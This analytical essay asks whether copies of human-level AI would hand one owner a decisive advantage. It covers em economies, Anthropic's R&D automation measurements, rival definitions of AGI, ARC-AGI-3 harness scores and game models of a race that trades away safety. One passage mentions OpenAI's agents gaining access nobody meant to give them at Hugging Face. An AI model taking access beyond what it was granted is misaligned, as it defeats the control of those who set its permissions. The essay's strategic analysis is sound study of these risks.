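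The economist Robin Hanson has given the most detailed account of what a society of copyable human-level minds might be like. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. Each of these emulations, or ems, thinks like the person it came from. Employers choose the most productive people and copy them, so most ems descend from fewer than a thousand humans. Competition between the copies drives wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human. An em with too much to do can make a copy of itself, which Hanson calls a spur, that works for a few hours and then ends or retires. Hanson estimates that such an economy might double every month or so.

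Humans lose nearly all their jobs in this world, but no single em, company or city takes control of it. Many owners can make copies, so each owner's workforce faces competitors that are as numerous and fast as it is. The ems' numbers, speed and low cost are enough to push unaided humans out of work, but they don't give any one owner power over the others. To gain that power, an owner would need to be the only one with copies for a while, or to have many more of them than anyone else.

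Good coordination could make a given number of copies more powerful. Human organisations lose a lot of effort to misunderstandings and rival ambitions, and an employee who resigns takes years of experience with her. Copies of one model could share their full working records, and Epoch AI points out that millions of copies could pool what they learn on the job. But copies would also tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them might all try the same approach to a problem and fail in the same way, where a thousand people with different training might try many approaches.

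### Why more minds may add little

One objection, familiar from internet forums, is that there is little reason to expect much from billions of copies of a human-level AI, because the world is not held back by a shortage of minds. Employers can already hire many people for under two dollars an hour. If minds were scarce, the argument goes, hundreds of millions of capable people would not be short of work, and reformers would campaign for higher birth rates. On this view, seventy billion people would not achieve much more than seven billion, just as people in the Bronze Age were intelligent enough to make steel but lacked hot enough furnaces.

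Returns to extra minds probably diminish. In a larger field, more people make the same discovery independently, researchers spend more time keeping up with one another, and more of them wait for the same equipment. But the comparison with seventy billion people leaves out most of the advantages of copies. Seventy billion people would need food, housing and schools, and very few of them would become chip designers, whereas the owner of a billion AI copies could assign them all to chip design. And low wages for people with little schooling don't show that another 100,000 first-rate semiconductor engineers would be worth little.

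The comparison, like the original argument from human brains, leaves out the case where only one side gains. If one side had ten times as many trained minds as the other, diminishing returns would shrink its advantage but not remove it.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 million human researchers and that research output grows with the square root of the workforce. Adding 10 million AI researchers of the same ability doubles the workforce but multiplies output by only about 1.4 (√2). Adding a billion makes the workforce 101 times as large and multiplies output by about 10 (√101). Output grows much less than the workforce, but a year would still produce about as much research as a decade did before.

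The square root is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the exponent chosen. If output grew with the workforce to the power of 0.3, the billion AIs would raise output only about fourfold, while a power of 0.8 would raise it fortyfold. The same exponent affects whether AI research could produce runaway growth.

Faster thinking avoids part of the penalty because many steps in research have to happen in sequence. A thousand mathematicians cannot build on a theorem until one of them has proved it. If they all think ten times faster, the theorem and whatever they build on it come ten times sooner, and nobody has more colleagues to keep up with. In the made-up example, a billion AIs at human speed do as much thinking in a year as 10 million AIs at a hundred times human speed. The billion slow AIs, working without the humans, would produce 10 times as much as the human researchers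 (√100). The 10 million fast AIs would produce 100 times as much, because there are as many of them as there were human researchers and each does a century's thinking every year. But an owner can't freely trade copies for speed. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so extra chips increase the number of copies more easily than the speed of each.

The hundredfold figure also ignores bottlenecks of the kind Chollet described. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking a hundred times faster makes them only about twice as fast overall:

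1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98.

Even infinitely fast thinking could not raise the overall speedup above a factor of 2. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reported a clear example of it in June 2026. Its Claude models were producing so much code that human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

More copies can help with slow experiments by running many at once, if there are enough laboratories. AI research has an advantage because most of its experiments run on computers, but they need the same chips that the AI researchers run on. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. If the same relation held for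 cuts in compute, a laboratory that moved half of its chips from experiments to AI researchers would slow by almost 40 percent. The AI researchers would have to make up that loss before they produced a net gain.

### What Anthropic's agents have added so far

Until 2026 there was little evidence about what a large workforce of copies could do. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how far Claude was automating the company's own research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, but probably several times the number of people who work at the company.

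Anthropic also introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it leads, doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90 percent, and none of the work reached AL5.

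Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to produce the ratings. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Even a perfectly accurate index would show only how much work staff delegate to Claude. A company could delegate a quarter of its research and go no faster, for example if its projects still had to wait for the remaining work.

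A separate Anthropic study from October 2026 suggests that human attention sets much of the pace. By August, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that engineers were committing about five times as much code as six months earlier, although, according to the study, more code is not necessarily better code. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

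The investor Tunguz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that a fortyfold increase in spending on compute produced about three times the work-hours. He also notes that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

Estimates of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress have risen quickly. In September, Anthropic published a technical report, called a system card, with its model Claude Opus 5.5. In it, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but did not establish a doubling, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The estimate in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

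The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

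METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, so even the November report doesn't quite show a doubling due to AI. Cotra, who now works at METR, nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may overstate progress on messier work. Infobae reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. Readers can't settle these questions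 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar problem across the whole subject, where almost all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them. Even if the answers were accurate, it would not be surprising if the company as a whole worked only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, that is the result if about 55 percent of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change.

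Output figures can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an individual speed-up of more than two times, which is large but much smaller than eight.

None of this tests Karnofsky's scenario directly, because Anthropic's agents mostly assist human researchers rather than replace them. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It found no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's index to near-full automation by the end of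 2027. His forecast assumes that a rise over a few months will continue into the tasks that people have so far been least willing or able to hand over. If the agents no longer had to wait for people, each could work up to five times as many hours, but this would take up to five times as much computing power, leaving less for experiments.

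## Where the decisive threshold is supposed to lie

A million copies of an AI are worth having only if the AI is good enough at the work that decides a contest. People who expect an endgame disagree about how good it must be, and some don't specify a level.

The lowest candidate threshold is average human ability. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that language models have already reached it. A much higher candidate is what the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls "full" AGI. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he reserves that term for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He points out that no individual human has this kind of intelligence, though a large group of top experts would have it collectively.

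One proposed threshold is AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Others put the threshold at the automation of AI research. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that does all AI research and development by itself and so produces markedly better AI. The highest proposed threshold is superintelligence.

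| Threshold | Does any human meet it? | Can anyone measure it? | Do current systems meet it? | Why it might be decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human ability | Yes, billions of people, though few are average at everything | Yes, with tests designed for people | Yes, according to Chen and colleagues | Cheap copies could outnumber human workers |
| Top-expert ability in every field | No | Field by field, if experts set and mark the work | Keep the Future Human lists no example | One system could replace a whole research organisation |
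| Most economically valuable work | No individual, only the workforce as a whole | Partly, through trials on real tasks and later through wages | OpenAI's president has hinted at it | Its owner could expand industry and arms production without more workers |
| Automated AI research | No individual, only whole laboratories | Partly, from work records and the pace of progress | No: people still direct the work at OpenAI and Anthropic | A lead might start to widen by itself |
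| Superintelligence | No, by definition | No agreed test exists | Only in single fields such as chess | Opponents could not anticipate its plans or weapons |

The reply that human brains already have human-level intelligence directly refutes only the claim that the first of these thresholds is decisive. Naam's remark about companies and research communities extends the reply to the next three, since a big university already has top experts in most fields and AI laboratories already do AI research.

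### Why "human level" is a range and a profile

People differ greatly in their ability at any kind of cognitive work, so "human level" covers a wide range. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI on which a system is "competent" from the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "expert" from the 90th. An AI that translates contracts at the competent level could replace many translators, but a law firm with a billion dollars at stake would still not use it.

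The width of the range of human intelligence matters for the endgame claim because it affects whether reaching human level is a distinct event. Yudkowsky argued that the range is narrow because all human brains have the same machinery. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that this doesn't imply AI will pass from the dullest human to the cleverest almost at once. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which barely move. A mechanic can fix a car with a broken fuel tank in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work has already been done. An inventor whose first car has just reached the same low speed may still need two centuries to make it fast.

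Some people may similarly be less intelligent because harmful mutations have damaged a good design. If so, human ability would vary widely no matter how hard it was to design a better mind. Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, and that AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago without then quickly surpassing living people.

Her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. The record in individual fields is mixed. The chess program Mac Hack beat an amateur, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in 1967, and it took another thirty years for a computer to beat the world champion. A crossing that slow gives rivals plenty of time to enter the human range before the leader leaves it, but some recent crossings have taken only months.

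Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, denies that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects AI to beat people in many respects, but he doesn't expect any single system to do everything better, because engineers always face trade-offs. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

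Kelly is right that a ranking needs weights. If an AI is better than a person at some abilities and worse at others, which of them is smarter depends on how much each ability counts. But an AI that is at least as good at every ability and better at some ranks higher under any positive weights. Möller argues in a short LessWrong post that this is the only way AI will ever reach human level across the board, because language models already know more than any person and think faster. By the time they catch up in planning and long-term coherence, they will be superhuman overall, so an AI that is exactly human-level may never exist. An AI's strengths are also related to one another. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite two 2024 studies which found that many abilities of AI models rise together with the computing power used in training.

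But Kelly's comparison with machines offers little reassurance to anyone worried about domination. No machine in 1914 could do everything a soldier did, yet machine guns still stopped infantry attacks. Similarly, an AI might swing the outcome of a war through one ability while remaining very bad at others.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, similarly remarks that an AI only needs to be superior in a few strategic domains to be dangerous. His main argument is that human intelligence is not general. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and humans cannot. One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in random order, the child would never learn to see properly, though the signal would contain the same information and a computer could in principle work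 out the permutation.

Yampolskiy places AGI far above human-level AI and treats it as the same thing as superintelligence. He then claims that the long dispute about how quickly AI will move from AGI to superintelligence is over, and that a sudden jump follows "from definitions". If the two are the same thing, then no time passes between them. But getting from human-level AI to his AGI could still take thirty years, however the terms are defined.

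### A score for human-level AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors made the most detailed attempt to quantify human-level intelligence. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and is based on a century of intelligence tests. They score an AI on ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

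GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57 percent. GPT-5 gets 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems, and 6 for hearing. It gets 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows, and 3 for speed. It gets zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. For example, it cannot recall a grocery list from yesterday's conversation unless someone supplies the text again.

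The method specifies tasks and lets graders choose the test questions, so anyone can apply it, but two graders may reach different scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that the equal weights are also a choice. They recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system that scored 90 percent overall but had no long-term memory would be seriously impaired.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much a model's overall score depends on how its separate scores are averaged. GPT-4 has full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture, so its ordinary average is 80 percent. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so one very low score pulls the result down. GPT-4's result falls to 6.3 percent when a tiny number replaces the zero. GPT-5 has 50 percent in culture, and its result falls only from 90 to 87.1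 percent. But a strict geometric mean of GPT-5's ten abilities would be zero, because it scores zero in one of them, memory.

An ordinary adult might not score 100 percent either. Answering the sample questions requires knowing the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and working out the value of an integral. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that a perfect score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension, which is more than a college degree requires.

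The ceiling on each ability is a bigger problem for the endgame claim. An AI that solves problems no mathematician can solve gets ten points for mathematics, the same as one that can do school calculus. The score also doesn't depend on how many copies the owner can run. An AI could become overwhelmingly useful in war while its score stayed at 70 percent, or reach 100 percent without giving its owner any great advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't claim otherwise. They separately define several strategically important kinds of AI, including one that can engineer a pandemic and one that can attack power grids and defence networks, and note that some of these could arrive before AGI.

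### Declarations that AGI has arrived

If AGI already exists, there should by now be some evidence for the claim that the first to build it wins. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion of the Nature article by Chen and his co-authors, that humans "are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". They assess AI as we assess people, by accumulating evidence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors think that the best language models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. An excerpt in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* describes a March 2025 Turing test in which human judges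 took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

The article came out four months after Hendrycks and his co-authors gave GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. The two groups mostly agree about what the models can do but disagree about which gaps matter. Chen and his co-authors accept general intelligence with weaknesses, since every human has some, while the score requires parity across all the abilities it covers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems in the 2025 study do not meet the standard of the well-educated adult.

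Chen and his co-authors also hold that general intelligence doesn't require autonomy, so a system that only answers questions could qualify. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but the outcome of a contest for power would depend heavily on whether the system could carry out a long operation by itself.

After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI with the words "AGI has arrived", according to Daily Pakistan. Huang cited no test that Astra had passed, and Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI and its rivals train their models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman's remarks and concludes that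 AGI has become a marketing term.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, disputed that Astra was AGI. He has long held that AGI requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, and he co-wrote the definition by which GPT-5 scored 57 percent. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AGI would exist by 2029, based on five tests. The AI would have to explain what is happening in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Passing three would be enough, so a model without a body could still qualify. Marcus's objection is stronger against Huang, who implies the question is settled, than against Chen, who openly accepts a lower standard.

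### Two scores on one benchmark

Much of the excitement about Astra came from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal before reaching it. People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the AI finishes and how few actions it needs, so it partly measures how quickly the AI learns. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

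On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded and that runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model can see, remember and do. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

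The difference in memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7 percent, even with the effort set to none. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. OpenAI had already found in July that such settings could triple an older model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

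The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. However, 99.9 percent is the better measure of what an owner could do with Astra, since anyone in a serious contest would use the better software.

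The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent, cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. This weakens the case for a decisive lead, because followers can write better software too.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. On 96 percent of the levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who finished. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. These games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world lacks. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

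Even if Huang was right, OpenAI does not seem to have gained a decisive advantage. At its launch, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, no higher than the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web. By late November, OpenAI was proposing limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that it cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards. A company with a decisive advantage would not have to worry about losing ground during a pause.

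If AGI has arrived, as Huang declared, its arrival did not immediately decide anything, though three months is a short time and OpenAI might not have tried to exploit an advantage if it had one. Rejecting Huang's declaration requires a stricter definition of AGI.

### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong reason to find such a threshold, because for years a large amount of money depended on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Willison, a clause in their contract meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract treated AGI as a single moment that would change the relationship between the two companies.

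The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had set a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions without being intelligent.

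Microsoft (2025) announced a third version on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Much less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 even after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would still stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft could lose access to confidential research methods before 2030.

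In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the procedure remained the same, but two months later they dropped both. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. When journalists asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

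The companies first defined AGI by the work it could do, then by profits, then by a panel's judgement, and finally replaced the test with calendar dates. They had other commercial reasons for the last change, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so this doesn't prove that a workable test is impossible. Still, with billions at stake, they preferred fixed dates to an argument about whether AGI had arrived.

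### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that no better definition would help. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test. Everyone who saw the explosion knew that the bomb worked, and its power followed from its physical properties. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the economy and security, but they have to define it by properties of the system, which only loosely determine those effects. A model's effects depend on how hospitals, companies and armies adapt to it, which can take decades. So we could tell that a system was transformative only long after its release.

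Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its surroundings allow it to do. A program that trades shares very well can't ruin a bank that hasn't given it access to an account. They therefore reject the idea of a critical level of capability at which people suddenly lose control.

The argument about slow adaptation is convincing for hospitals but less so for an AI laboratory, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as it finishes training. A cyberattack doesn't depend on its victims reorganising either. And a sufficiently capable system might obtain access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The two authors give good reasons to doubt that the economy will change on the day somebody announces AGI, but they can't rule out a narrower threshold in AI research or military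 technology.

OpenAI has moved some way towards Narayanan and Kapoor's position. The Decoder reports that the company no longer expects AGI to arrive in a single dramatic moment, but through a continuous series of improvements. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI contrasts the view that AI is a "normal technology", the phrase Narayanan and Kapoor made popular, with a view centred on superintelligence. It wants light regulation for AI at about today's level of capability.

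### Was the line always higher?

A defender of the endgame claim can accept all of this and answer that the decisive threshold is superintelligence, not AGI. Some commentators date AGI to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and regard superintelligence as the only transition that matters. Part of the literature does focus on superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and Bostrom's 2014 book is about superintelligence. The US-China commission, however, called for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If the defender is right, the commission chose the wrong target.

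Moving the threshold to automated research makes the claim more precise. The claim then has a mechanism, though its strength depends on whether automated research would cause runaway growth. It also has a recognisable end point, when AI improves AI with no human involvement. OpenAI hasn't reached that point. According to Fortune (2026), its researchers ran experiments at a record rate in August, and agents now answer many of the questions that used to go to internal help sessions, but people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. The claim can also be tested, because it predicts that a laboratory's lead will grow once it automates its research. The prediction is wrong if two laboratories automate their research within a few months of each other and stay a few months apart.

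This threshold is already influencing policy proposals. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. But that rule requires a way to measure "much more capable", and full automation will probably come gradually, as a rising percentage of the work, so people could argue for months about whether a laboratory had reached the threshold.

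If superintelligence means an AI clever enough to overpower everyone else, then it is decisive by definition, and calling it decisive adds no information about the world. Whenever an AI failed to bring victory, a defender of the claim could reply that it was not yet superintelligent. Chen and colleagues complain about sceptics who respond to each AI success by predicting failure at the next step. Proponents of an endgame protect the opposite prediction in the same way if they raise the decisive threshold each time AI crosses it.

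A definition in terms of measured ability avoids the circle. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the piece that actually comes next a probability of pᵢ at each of N steps, then

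perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it an even chance has a perplexity of 2, which is better. Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figure is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also has no natural human level, since Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next word worse than even small language models do. OpenAI wants the first threshold to mark the point where people can no longer reliably monitor a model, which may be very different from the point where its owner could defeat a rival.

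### What a usable definition must contain

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* judges definitions of AGI partly by whether they specify which people the AI is compared with and whether it must act on its own or may wait for instructions. It rates the definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors highly on the first point and finds it ambiguous on the second. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the usual definitions assume a polymath, although human abilities vary widely.

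A definition of the decisive threshold has to compare the AI with the rival state or company its owner will face, not with a well-educated adult, and state how far the AI must exceed that rival and at which tasks. It should also specify the AI's software, budget, speed and number of copies, since changing the software harness alone moved Astra's score by 37 points. Where one weakness could stop an operation, the definition should set a minimum for each ability rather than rely on an average.

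Finally, the definition has to state, before anyone builds the AI, what it would enable its owner to do and by when. For automated research, the definition might describe a system that runs for six months on a given number of chips without human input and produces a model that beats any rival's on tests that an outside body keeps secret. A proponent could then predict that the owner's lead will double within a year. Someone who expects AI to disarm a nuclear power should say what share of that country's submarines the AI must locate at the same time, and that definition need not mention AGI.

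## Game models of a race with one prize

Game models are used to work out what rational players would do, given what each player gains or loses in each outcome. The best-known models of the AI race assume a prize that only the first developer can win. They can show how dangerous a contest for such a prize would be and which changes would make it less dangerous. Because the prize is an assumption of these models, their results aren't evidence that it exists.

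### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first true AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Caution therefore slows a team down, and μ measures how much skill matters by comparison. Cutting corners rarely changes who wins if μ is 10, but almost entirely determines the winner if μ is 0.1.

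Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. Both start with safety of 0.6. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.6 to it, so its expected utility rises by about 0.006. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep lowering their safety until it reaches 0.5, where the two are equal. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected utility is 0.25, compared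 with 0.5 if both were completely safe.

With n teams, the level at which nobody wants to cut further is

s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Five teams would run a risk of 80 percent instead of 50. Two teams with half as much enmity (e = 0.5) would run no risk at all.

More information can increase the risk. If each of the two fierce rivals knows only its own skill, it chooses a level of safety equal to half that skill, because a weak team has to take risks to have a chance. The winner's skill averages two thirds, so the risk is 67 percent. If both teams know both skills, the leader can take precautions as long as it would still beat a rival that takes none. Its safety then equals its lead in skill, which averages one third, so the risk is again 67 percent. At e = 0.5, the risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own skill and 42 percent when they know everyone's,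 so full information is not always the most dangerous case. Extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful and that nobody will build another one afterwards, so their model has no second place. The variable e represents all the harm of losing, combining a team's dislike of its rival with the damage the rival's success would do. Two chip makers may detest each other, but neither would think the other's success as bad as a worldwide disaster unless the winner could ruin the loser. So a value of e near 1 is plausible mainly if AI is decisive, which is the point in dispute.

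### The suicide region

A more recent model reaches a bleaker conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that can each deploy AGI first. The leader's payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.

V is the economic value of AGI, and π is the probability that it turns out safe. D is what a catastrophe would cost each side, I is the leader's investment, and S is the follower's share of the value. The follower gets

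SπV − (1 − π)D.

A catastrophe would hit both sides no matter who caused it, so the catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs. The term cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better by (1 − 2S)πV − I.

The following illustration uses made-up numbers: V = 100, D = 200, I = 5 and π = 0.8.

| Follower's share (S) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from going first |
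|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −40 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

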